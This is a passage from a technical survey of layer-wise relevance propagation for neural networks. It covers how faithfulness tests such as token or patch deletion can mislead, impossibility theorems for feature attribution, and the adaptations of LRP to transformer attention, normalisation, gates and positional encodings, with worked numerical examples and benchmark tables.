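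Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) did this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. Training for such models usually masks only 12% or 15% of words, while a deletion test masks up to 100%. The researchers therefore fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify texts by leaving half of each training batch intact and masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. They also checked statistically whether the masked test inputs produced unusual activations inside the model.

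One test masks the highest-ranked words in steps and counts an explanation as faithful only if this hurts the model's performance more than masking random words does. Across 16 datasets, methods that themselves mask words were generally more faithful than methods based on gradients. Some of that advantage comes from the test itself, which makes the same kind of change to the input as the masking methods do.

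Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B project extends the idea from fine-tuning to pretraining. The model learns to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked, so no pattern of masks falls outside its training distribution. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, which suggests that training a model to handle masked inputs need not severely reduce its performance.

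This approach answers the objection about distribution shift without switching to a substitute network. But the results apply only to models trained this way, so they don't show whether LRP's scores for an ordinary chatbot are faithful.

### The replacement value and the order of removal

An experimenter testing an ordinary model must choose what replaces the deleted parts. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) studied how much this choice matters in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They built 40 versions of the deletion test by combining five ways of filling the gaps, four patch sizes and two ResNet-50 networks trained differently. The fillings ranged from the average colour to new image content generated by a diffusion model. They used each version to rank LRP, several gradient methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet photographs.

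The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant patches were removed first and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. The table shows four of the set-ups. Saliency here means the size of the gradient.

| Filling | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content from other training images | Most relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
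| Content from other training images | Least relevant | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

Most studies use a single version of the test, so a researcher could make almost any method look best by choosing the right version. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates this by deliberately making innocent-looking changes to settings that greatly alter the evaluation results.

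Blücher and colleagues found a pattern behind the disagreement. Let R be the area under the curve for random deletion, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a filling disrupts the network badly, even random deletion destroys the prediction, so R is low and a good ranking can't make the score fall much faster. Removing the most relevant patches first can gain at most R over random deletion, while removing the least relevant first can gain up to 1 − R. If R is 0.2, these limits are 0.2 and 0.8, so removing the least relevant patches first separates the methods better.

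The two limits always add up to 1, so Blücher and colleagues combined the two orders by measuring the area between their curves. LRP's designers had described this measure years earlier, but later studies had largely ignored it. Combining the orders reduced the number of rankings to 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 versions fell to 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate orders.

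The final comparison used 25 patches per image and filled in removed patches by extending the surrounding pixels. Shapley values are calculated by removing many combinations of patches.

| Method | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same filling as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, worst other filling | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| PredDiff, a form of leave-one-out | 0.33 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
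| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient×input | 0.05 |
| Random ranking | 0 |

LRP did well here for a method that needs only one backward pass. Its basic rule would only have matched gradient×input, so its lead must come from its modified rules. But the 40 versions of the test can agree and still share a bias, because they all used ImageNet. Like the earlier blurring test, they can give a high score to a heat-map that finds the main object regardless of the class.

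Even a steep curve can be misleading. In a deletion test described in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. The review interprets this as a sign that the method had found adversarial changes, small alterations that happen to fool a network. It notes that LRP and occlusion did not have this problem.

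Tests on language models have their own hidden biases. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a "soft" test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how well the model's output is preserved. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random attributions scored 0.132, while six established methods scored between 0.032 and 0.089. The random attributions did better because their values were larger on average, so the test kept about 80 words of a review, compared with 8 to 21 for the other methods.

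Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words. Random scores then came last on average on both Llama and Mistral. In the companion test, which removes high-scoring words instead of keeping them, random scores still beat two of the eight real methods on one model and three on the other. Huang and Chan's own method came first in that test. They did not test LRP, and their correction still gives the model embeddings replaced with zeros.

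Other recent work still removes inputs in only one way. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaced sentences in prompts to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with end-of-sequence tokens, always from highest attribution to lowest. Its method won all 40 comparisons in one set of tests. Given what Blücher and colleagues found for images, these wins are much weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be, because they all used the same replacement and order.

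### When one input can stand in for another

Better replacements do not help when an input contains the same evidence twice. The earlier film-review classifier lost nothing when "dreadful" disappeared, because "awful" was still there. A network with two hidden neurons can do the same:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − h₂

As x₁ + x₂ increases from 0 to 1, y also increases from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger sums. If x₁ = x₂ = 1, then h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 1. Setting just one input to zero changes h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0, which leaves y at 1. The leave-one-out score of each input is therefore 0, although setting both to zero lowers y by 1.

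The basic LRP rule gives h₁ a relevance of 2 and h₂ a relevance of −1. Each input receives 1 from h₁. The contributions to h₂ are 1, 1 and a bias of −1, which sum to 1, so h₂ passes −1 to each input and +1 to the bias. Each input therefore ends up with 0, and the bias holds all the relevance. If the rule ignored the bias when dividing relevance, h₂ would pass only −0.5 to each input, and each would end up with 0.5. The z⁺-rule also gives each input 0.5, because it sends no relevance to h₂ and splits the output of 1 evenly through h₁.

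The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, gives the same answer by a different route. It starts with every input removed, restores them one at a time and credits each with the change in output when it returns. It then averages the credit over all possible orders. For n inputs, with v(S) for the output when only the inputs in set S are present and s for the number of inputs in S, the formula is:

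φᵢ = Σ_S [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In the example, the first input restored raises y from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | How much does y fall if only this input disappears? |
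| Basic LRP rule | 0 | 0 | What is the slope of y at this input, times the input's value? |
| z⁺-rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much did this input feed the neurons that raised y? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does y rise, on average over all orders, when this input returns? |

Each of the four rows is correct for what it measures. The z⁺-rule matches the Shapley value here only by coincidence. In the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), with inputs of 1 and 2, the Shapley values are −0.5 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂, while the z⁺-rule gives 0.67 and 1.33, so the two disagree on whether x₁ raised or lowered the output.

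A deletion test on the redundant network can't distinguish between the scores, because y goes from 1 to 1 to 0 whichever input is removed first. If we add a third input that the network ignores, the z⁺-rule does better on the test. It ranks the ignored input last, so y runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the area over the curve is 0.5. The basic rule gives all three inputs a score of 0, so their order is arbitrary. If the ignored input is removed first or second, y runs 1, 1, 1, 0 and the area is only 0.25. Averaged over all possible orders, the basic rule's area is 0.33.

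The z⁺-rule therefore performs better on the deletion test than the basic rule, even though the basic rule matches the leave-one-out scores exactly. Removing inputs cumulatively can favour a different method from removing them one at a time, and You and colleagues observed this with two versions of LRP on the language model BERT.

This problem remains even when the model has been trained on masked inputs. Steerling-8B's input attribution is a leave-one-out score computed with masks, so it would give each of two interchangeable words a score near zero. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar recalculate the ranking after every round of masking, so once one of the two words is masked, the other can rise in the ranking. This makes their test fairer to methods that miss redundancy at first, but it evaluates a series of explanations rather than the single heat-map a user would see.

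### Impossibility theorems, and whether they cover LRP

Some critics go further and prove that no attribution of a certain type can answer the questions people ask of it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) do so in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They define an attribution method as a rule that takes a model's function, an input, and a baseline (a reference input or a distribution of them) and returns a score for each feature. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

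- **Completeness:** the scores sum to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with some of the baseline lying outside the neighbourhood being studied. Its other assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks can do this.

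Suppose a user looks only at the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the model's output. The user has some worst-case chance of being right when the output would rise, and another when it would fall. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, a total the user could also reach by tossing a coin.

Two models with one feature show why. In both, the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 2 as x goes from 1 to 2. Completeness gives the feature an attribution of f(2) − f(0) = 2 in both models, but at the input the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. The attribution measures the total change in output from the baseline to the input, while the user wants to know how the output changes near the input.

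This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested how well attribution methods predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. The gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

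LRP does not fit the theorem's definitions, even though, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* observes, conservation in every layer makes the input scores sum to the output. LRP's scores depend on the particular network as well as the function it computes, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. The scores also sum to f(x), with no baseline subtracted.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that leaving out the baseline also leads to a contradiction. A model that always outputs 5 ignores its inputs, so a sensible method gives each input a score of 0, yet the scores are supposed to sum to 5. The basic rule avoids the contradiction by assigning the 5 to a bias, as in the redundancy example, but the input scores then no longer sum to the output.

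The theorem does not apply to the basic rule, whether or not the network has biases. In a ReLU network without biases, the rule's scores sum to the output, but doubling all the inputs always doubles the output. Such networks cannot compute a function that rises to 3 and falls back to 2, so they are not as rich as the theorem assumes. Networks with biases are rich enough, but the scores are no longer complete. The basic rule can even be used to answer the narrow question on which SHAP fails. Dividing a feature's relevance by its value (if that isn't zero) gives the slope, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the slope is reliable for questions about small enough changes.

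The z⁺-rule escapes on a technicality. It is not linear, since it gave x₁ a third of the relevance in a network that computes x₂. But it fails in just the way the theorem describes. Take two networks, both with inputs x₁ = x₂ = 1:

- Network A: y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- Network B: y = ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂) − ReLU(4x₁)

A and B both output 2, and the z⁺-rule gives every input a relevance of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in x₁ raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The z⁺ scores don't show this difference, but the basic rule's scores do, with 1 and 1 for A and −1 and 3 for B.

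*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable across models and complete when features are strongly correlated. Training can produce equally accurate models that rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one model to the next unless it leaves the pair unranked. This limit also applies to LRP, but someone explaining a single model loses nothing by giving up stability across models.

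### What a deletion test can still establish

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly instead of using an attribution. In one example, they check whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a response more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

A deletion test queries the network directly, so its raw results remain valid despite the objections. If covering three patches makes the "horse" score collapse, that is a fact about the network, whatever method picked the patches. How much the result explains depends on what replaces the deleted input. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed a source tag from a horse photograph, the classifier's prediction changed. The edited image was still an ordinary photograph, so distribution shift is an unlikely reason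 for the change. Distribution shift is harder to rule out when a prompt is full of end-of-sequence tokens.

The test compares methods most convincingly when a ranking beats a random one with several replacements, in both removal orders, and with equal amounts removed. A method that passes has found inputs that matter together, while one that repeatedly fails has probably not found what the network relies on. The test uses only the order of the inputs, so it can miss a wrong sign. In network B, for example, the z⁺-rule and the basic rule put the inputs in compatible orders but disagree about the direction of x₁'s effect.

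Judging a method's test result also requires an upper limit for comparison. Arras, Osman and Samek suggest a brute-force search for the order of removal that gives the best possible result, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use a version of that search on text. No attribution method can score better on the test than the order found by a complete search, so it can only offer an approximation that takes less computation. Blücher and colleagues' results support LRP in that role for image classifiers, where one backward pass did about as well as removing each patch in turn.

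## Rebuilding LRP for transformers: attention, normalisation and gates

LRP's designers wrote its rules for weighted sums followed by simple activation functions such as ReLU. These rules fail on three other operations in transformers. Softmax turns attention scores into weights, attention multiplies those weights by other activations, and normalisation divides activations by their typical size. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons that gradients give unreliable explanations of transformers. Their method, CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants. Two years later, Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, which also sends relevance through the attention weights.

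### Three operations that break the older rules

An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token it can look at. Multiplying the query by a token's key gives that token's attention logit. Softmax turns these logits x into attention weights s that sum to one:

sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ)

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there are two tokens, with values 1 and 5 (real values are long lists of numbers) and attention logits 1.386 and 0. Since exp(1.386) is about 4 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Suppose the layers above have given this output a relevance of 1.8.

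The ε-rule divides relevance among inputs that a layer multiplies by fixed weights. Attention multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the text. Applying the rule twice, treating the attention weights as fixed the first time and the values as fixed the second, would distribute the full relevance of 1.8 each time, for a total of 3.6. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this approach always doubles the relevance.

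**Softmax.** If both logits are 0, softmax still gives each token a weight of 0.5. The ε-rule passes no relevance to the logits, because neither contributed anything. Earlier adaptations of LRP passed all the relevance to the logits anyway, either by giving each logit the relevance of its own weight or by spreading the unexplained part evenly. Both methods can give relevance to a logit of 0, which can produce enormous scores one layer down. Suppose a logit of 0 receives a relevance of 0.5 and is the sum of two contributions, 2 and −2. With ε at one millionth, the ε-rule gives those contributions relevances of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000. When Achtibat and colleagues tried these methods on LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, scores that should have been between −4 and 4 reached about 10¹⁵, and the heat-maps looked like random noise.

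**Normalisation.** One common kind, RMSNorm, divides each activation by the root mean square of all of them. For activations of 3 and 4, that is about 3.54, so the outputs are 0.85 and 1.13. LRP could approximate this operation by its slopes at the current input. For the first output, slope times input is 0.54 for the 3 and −0.54 for the 4. These cancel because doubling both activations would leave the outputs unchanged. The approximation therefore assigns the entire 0.85 to a constant term, which acts like a bias. For LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average, Ali and colleagues calculated that the constant term's share is the variance divided by the sum of the variance and a tiny stabilising constant, or more than 99.99% at typical settings. Since a transformer normalises before or after every layer, almost no relevance would reach the words.

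CP-LRP solves this by treating the divisor as a fixed number, and AttnLRP keeps this rule. Dividing by 3.54 is then a linear step, so the input 3 receives all 0.85 of the first output's relevance.

However, the rule leaves out the 4's effect on the first output. Without the 4, the root mean square would fall to 2.12 and the first output would rise to 1.41, yet the 4 gets zero relevance for that output. Neither method detects anything that affects the answer only by changing the divisor.

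### One attention step, explained twice

CP-LRP also treats the attention weights as fixed, so the values receive all the relevance (0.8 and 1.0). The logits, and the queries and keys that produce them, receive none.

AttnLRP first divides the output into its two terms, 0.8 and 1.0, and then gives half of each term to the value and half to the weight. In full, with A for an attention weight, V for a value, O for an output and p for a position in the list of numbers that makes up a value, the weight that token j gives to token i receives:

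R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

The relevance of the values follows the same formula, with the sum over j instead of p. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values. If either factor is zero, the product is zero, so each receives half the relevance. In the example, the values receive 0.4 and 0.5, and so do the weights.

The relevance of the weights then goes through softmax. AttnLRP approximates softmax by its slopes at the current logits and lets a bias term keep whatever the slopes leave over:

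R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

For the first logit, the formula gives 1.386 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.9), or about −0.44. The second logit gets 0 because the formula multiplies by the logit, which is 0.

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First value (1) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Second value (5) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| First attention logit (1.386) | 0 | −0.44 |
| Second attention logit (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax bias | 0 | 1.34 |
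| Total | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The negative score makes sense because raising the first logit moves attention from the token with value 5 to the token with value 1, which lowers the output. CP-LRP cannot capture this effect, and its scores show only that both tokens contributed positively.

The size of the score is harder to defend. Setting the first logit to 0 would split attention evenly and raise the output to 3, so the logit's actual effect is −1.2. AttnLRP's score is less than half that size, partly because the method assigns half the relevance to the values.

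The bias term holds 1.34, about three quarters of the total. Achtibat and colleagues regard this relevance as preserved, since softmax gives nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. They also show why leaving the bias term out is worse. The first logit would then receive 0.4 from the first weight and 0.5 from the second, for a total of +0.9, even though raising that logit lowers the output. But softmax has no bias parameter to inspect or remove, and the scores that can reach the words add up to only 0.46 of the original 1.8.

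### When each method misleads

To complete "The red box holds a key. The blue box holds a coin. So in the blue box there is a", a model probably needs an attention head that attends to "coin" and copies it. The second "blue" determines where the head attends. CP-LRP credits "coin" for that step and gives the second "blue" nothing, although changing that word to "red" would change the answer. AttnLRP can credit the second "blue" through the query.

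AttnLRP can also fail to explain why a head attends to a token, because the slopes of softmax approach zero when one token gets nearly all the attention. If the two logits in the numerical example were 10 and 0, the first token would have 99.995% of the attention and the output would be almost exactly 1. The first logit's relevance would be only about −0.0009, yet setting that logit to 0 would raise the output to 3. AttnLRP therefore gives almost no explanation of the head's choice in the case where a reader most wants one. Achtibat and colleagues discuss the vanishing slopes and note that some relevance still passes through attention, because the values receive their half regardless. But that relevance doesn't explain why the head chose the token.

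The opposite problem arises when a head's attention weights don't depend on the text. Suppose all its logits are always 0, so it averages the values 1 and 5 to get 3. This operation is linear, and removing the values lowers the output by 0.5 and 2.5 respectively. CP-LRP gives the same scores. AttnLRP gives 0.25 and 1.25 and sends the other 1.5 to the softmax bias, because it assigns half the relevance to the attention weights even when nothing in the text influenced them.

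Neither treatment is right for every head, and researchers still use both. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists a new method for vision transformers, DAVE, that holds the attention weights fixed as CP-LRP does, while *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that process pictures and text. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing softmax in vision transformers when speed matters, because doing so made little difference to their results.

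### Activations, gates and expert routing

Linear layers follow the ε-rule. So do the additions that write each layer's output into the residual stream, since an addition is a weighted sum whose weights are all 1.

An activation function has one input and one output, so LRP passes relevance through it unchanged, as it does with ReLU. Many language models use SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. SiLU's slope, like tanh's, can be close to zero where its output isn't, so LRP passes back relevance that a gradient would lose.

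Many language models, including LLaMA 2, also have gates in their MLP blocks. The block computes two weighted sums of the same input, applies SiLU to one (the gate), and multiplies the result by the other (the signal). If the gate's sum is 2, SiLU turns it into 1.76, and multiplying by a signal of 3 gives 5.28. AttnLRP assigns 2.64 to each side. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gates, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by analogy, treating the gate as a constant, which gives the signal all 5.28. According to Arras and colleagues, this "signal-take-all" rule goes back to earlier work on recurrent networks, which use gates to decide what to remember. The rule fits the idea that a gate only controls how much gets through, but in these MLP blocks the gate and the signal both come from the same words, and zeroing either one would remove the whole 5.28.

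Mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral 8x7b, add a router. For each token, the router scores several MLP blocks (the experts), keeps the few with the highest scores, and uses softmax to turn those scores into weights for the experts' outputs. The arithmetic is the same as in attention, and AttnLRP applies the same rules. In Achtibat and colleagues' tests, AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP was largest on Mixtral, which has the most operations of this kind.

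Neither method explains the selection of experts, though. Experts the router does not select never enter the softmax, so their scores receive no relevance. If removing a word would have sent a token to a different expert, the relevance scores will not show it, because the switch is discontinuous and the slopes describe only the experts already chosen.

### LRP as a gradient with parts of the network held constant

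Arras and colleagues prove that CP-LRP and AttnLRP, with ε set to zero, give the same scores as gradient×input on a slightly altered network. The altered network produces the same outputs, but the software treats certain quantities as constants when it computes the gradients. PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, does this with its "detach" command.

The product rule shows how it works. Write [ ] around a quantity that the software treats as constant, and replace a product ab with:

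½ab + [½ab]

The value is still ab, but only the first half responds to a change in a, so the slope is ½b instead of b. Multiplying by a gives ½ab, half the product's value, as AttnLRP requires. Similarly, one can write an activation function g(z) as z · [g(z)/z] and treat the ratio g(z)/z as constant. The slope is then g(z)/z, and multiplying it by z assigns the whole output g(z) to the input.

| Operation | Held constant in CP-LRP | Held constant in AttnLRP |
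|---|---|---|
| Linear layers and additions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Activation functions | Ratio of output to input | Ratio of output to input |
| Normalisation | The divisor | The divisor |
| Attention weights × values | The weights | Half of each product |
| Softmax | Its output | Nothing |
| Query × key | No relevance arrives | Half of each product |
| Gate × signal | The gate | Half of each product |

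This version is easier to understand and to run. It doesn't divide by small sums, so there is no ε to choose. Arras and colleagues compared it with the toolbox released with AttnLRP and found it 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a Llama model with a billion parameters. Others have also used it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), for example, applies it to transformers that forecast time series.

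When all the quantities in CP-LRP's column of the table are held constant, the rest of the network is linear in the token embeddings. In a linear network, LRP's scores are leave-one-out scores. A token's CP-LRP score is therefore how much the logit would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero while every attention weight, divisor, gate and activation ratio kept its old value. In the real model all of those would change too, so how well the score predicts a real deletion depends on how much they change and how far their effects cancel.

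No such sentence exists for AttnLRP, because its altered network still contains softmax and products of text-dependent quantities. The network is therefore not linear, and AttnLRP's scores are slopes that hold only near the current input. Ali and colleagues had objected to gradients in transformers because gradients reflect the function only locally. AttnLRP restores the path through softmax, which adds information about where the model attended but also brings back part of that weakness.

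Results for "CP-LRP" from different years may come from somewhat different methods, which complicates comparisons between them. Arras and colleagues report that early implementations of LRP for transformers, including the one by Ali and colleagues, applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the activation functions in the MLP blocks. The first complete implementation they know of dates from 2023.

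### Which older objections carry over

Sixt and colleagues proved that heat-maps can become nearly the same for every answer, but only for rules whose shares are never negative. The language-model versions mostly use the ε-rule, which keeps negative shares, so the proof does not apply to them and the known mechanism for this collapse is absent. Their scores may still depend only weakly on the answer, as happened with the αβ-rule.

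Vision transformers are a less clear case because Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule for them. They set γ to 0.25 in the convolutional layer and 0.05 in the linear layers outside attention. These values keep most of the negative shares but don't rule out convergence.

Achtibat and colleagues suspect that language models don't need this smoothing because text is made of separate tokens, while pixel values vary continuously, but they did not test this. If they are wrong, or right only about some models, the language-model versions would have the gradient's noise as well as its sensitivity to the answer.

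Implementation invariance remains a problem. The complaint by You and colleagues about the order of multiplication applies directly to the half-and-half rule, and softmax provides another example. Adding 1 to both logits in the two-token example makes them 2.386 and 1. The weights are still 0.8 and 0.2 and the output is still 1.8, because softmax depends only on the difference between logits. But AttnLRP's scores for the logits change from −0.44 and 0 to −0.76 and 0.32. Their total stays at −0.44, but the second logit now seems to have contributed positively to the output.

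Whether this changes the tokens' scores depends on where the extra 1 came from. If it came from a bias in the layer that computes the keys, the bias absorbs its share of the relevance and the tokens' scores do not change. If it came from a feature shared by all the tokens' embeddings, the second token's key receives 0.16 instead of 0, and the first token's key receives −0.38 instead of −0.22. The shared feature moves relevance from one token to another even though it has no effect on the attention weights. CP-LRP avoids this by ignoring the logits.

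The theoretical justification hasn't improved much either. Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules from deep Taylor decomposition, but they choose the reference point separately for each operation. They use the actual input for both softmax and products, but include a bias term only for softmax. For normalisation they use zero, where the slope can be 1,000 or more. With a slope of 1,000, the expansion predicts an output of 3,000 for an activation of 3, when the true output is 0.85. The correction of nearly −3,000 then goes to the same activation, because the slope with respect to every other activation is zero at that reference point. This gives the sensible rule that CP-LRP already had, but the derivation adds little support to it. Sixt and Landgraf had warned that a free choice of reference points could justify any explanation.

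Achtibat and colleagues' choices are reasonable, and they give practical grounds for them, such as numerical stability. But trust in the scores has to rest on experiments. For language models, the main question to test is which parts of the computation one may hold constant, whereas the dispute for image classifiers was over how much weight to give positive contributions.

### Relevance for positions

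In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that both methods leave out positional encoding. Transformers need this extra information about where each token stands because attention by itself takes no account of word order. The paper's method, PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), treats a token and its position as separate inputs and gives each its own relevance, but otherwise uses AttnLRP's rules.

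How it does this depends on the encoding:

- **Learned and sinusoidal encodings** add a list of numbers for the position to the token's embedding. The ε-rule divides relevance between the two parts of the sum.
- **Rotary encodings**, which most recent language models use, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This is a multiplication, so the rotation receives half the relevance. It happens in every layer, and PA-LRP collects the position's relevance from each layer separately.
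- **ALiBi** changes each attention logit by an amount that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The ε-rule divides the logit's relevance between this term and the rest, and then divides the term's share between the two positions.

In three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, positions received between 9% and 22% of the total relevance. Methods that report only the embeddings' relevance leave this share out, so their scores do not add up to the output.

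Bakish and colleagues also give the example of a tiny attention layer with ALiBi in which all the weights that read the tokens are set to zero, so only the positions affect the output. The older rules give both tokens a score of zero, which Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful. That is debatable, because replacing either token with any other would not change the output, so zero is the correct score for the tokens themselves. The example does show that the explanation leaves out the positions, but this matters only if the explanation is meant to include them.

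The rule for ALiBi also has a weakness much like the one in softmax. Its scores depend on where position numbering starts. ALiBi uses only the distance between tokens, so positions 12 and 10 have the same effect in the model as positions 102 and 100. But the rule sets the later position's share to its number divided by the distance, which is 6 in the first case and 51 in the second.

Unlike the other language-model versions of LRP, PA-LRP gets its final score for each token by adding up the positive relevance and discarding the negative. A token whose embedding holds relevances of 3 and −2.5 gets a score of 3 from them, not 0.5. Since this happens after the backward pass, it does not bring back the collapse that Sixt and colleagues found. But the scores can't show that a token counts against the answer, and they don't sum to the output, even though restoring conservation was one of the arguments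 for including positions. In an ablation on film reviews, the method did better with this way of combining layers than without it.

### From hand-written rules to single operations

Each new architecture has so far needed its own adaptation of LRP. The AttnLRP toolbox, for example, contains a modified copy of every model family it supports. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to remove this need with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as adding, multiplying and reshaping rather than to whole layers. Software for training neural networks records every such operation in a graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward and applies a relevance rule at each step.

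The difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients need. The slope of a + b with respect to either term is always 1, so the software doesn't keep a or b, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP handles this with placeholders called promises:

1. On reaching an addition, it sets the relevance aside and continues backward until it finds operations that did store their values.
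2. It replays the steps from there forward to recover a and b.
3. It divides the relevance at the addition and sends the shares down the path it has already explored.

Lee and Millan Arias prove that DynamicLRP's running time grows no faster than that of an ordinary backward pass. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP was faster than the AttnLRP toolbox (9.7 images per second against 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB).

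DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in the graphs of 15 models for text, images and sound. One was Mamba, a state-space model that replaces attention with a running summary updated at every token. The earlier, hand-made MambaLRP also works by holding chosen terms constant, as Arras and colleagues note. DynamicLRP needed no Mamba-specific code, but it lacked a rule for one variant of the list-splitting operation, which accounts for 24 of the 25 missing steps.

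Coverage means only that the software has a rule for each step, and the rule may be a poor one. For example, DynamicLRP divides relevance at an addition in proportion to the absolute size of the terms, while the ε-rule keeps their signs. If 5 and −3 add up to 2, and the sum has a relevance of 2, the ε-rule gives the terms 5 and −3, but DynamicLRP gives them 1.25 and 0.75, so the term that lowered the sum gets positive relevance. In 2015, Bach and colleagues used this kind of split as an example of a rule that conserves relevance without being meaningful.

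It also makes the scores depend on the order of addition. The table shows what happens to three terms that sum to 2:

| Term | ε-rule, either order | Absolute split, (5 − 4) + 1 | Absolute split, 5 + (−4 + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| −4 | −4 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The residual stream is a long chain of such additions, so the choice could matter a lot in a transformer. The shares at these additions are never negative, so this part of the network again uses the kind of rule that Sixt and colleagues' theorem is about. Lee and Millan Arias report faithfulness close to that of the specialised tools, but they tested only two image models and two text models, the latter with 335 million and 780 million parameters. They did not test Mamba.

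## What input tests on language models found, and where they disagree

CP-LRP and AttnLRP can give the same word different scores, and the arithmetic alone doesn't show which score is better. Researchers have tested both methods by deleting tokens, checking whether relevance falls on the words that ought to matter, and comparing relevance with leave-one-out scores. Which method does better depends on the test and the model.

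### Deleting tokens from LLaMA 2's input

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues ran the deletion test on the 2023 model LLaMA 2-7b. The model classified IMDB film reviews or predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles. Each score is the area between the curves for the two removal orders.

| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
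| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Gradient×input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random ranking | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.82 | 2.01 |

Gradient-weighted attention rollout weights the attention by its gradients before combining it across layers. AtMan suppresses the attention paid to a token and records the effect on the output.

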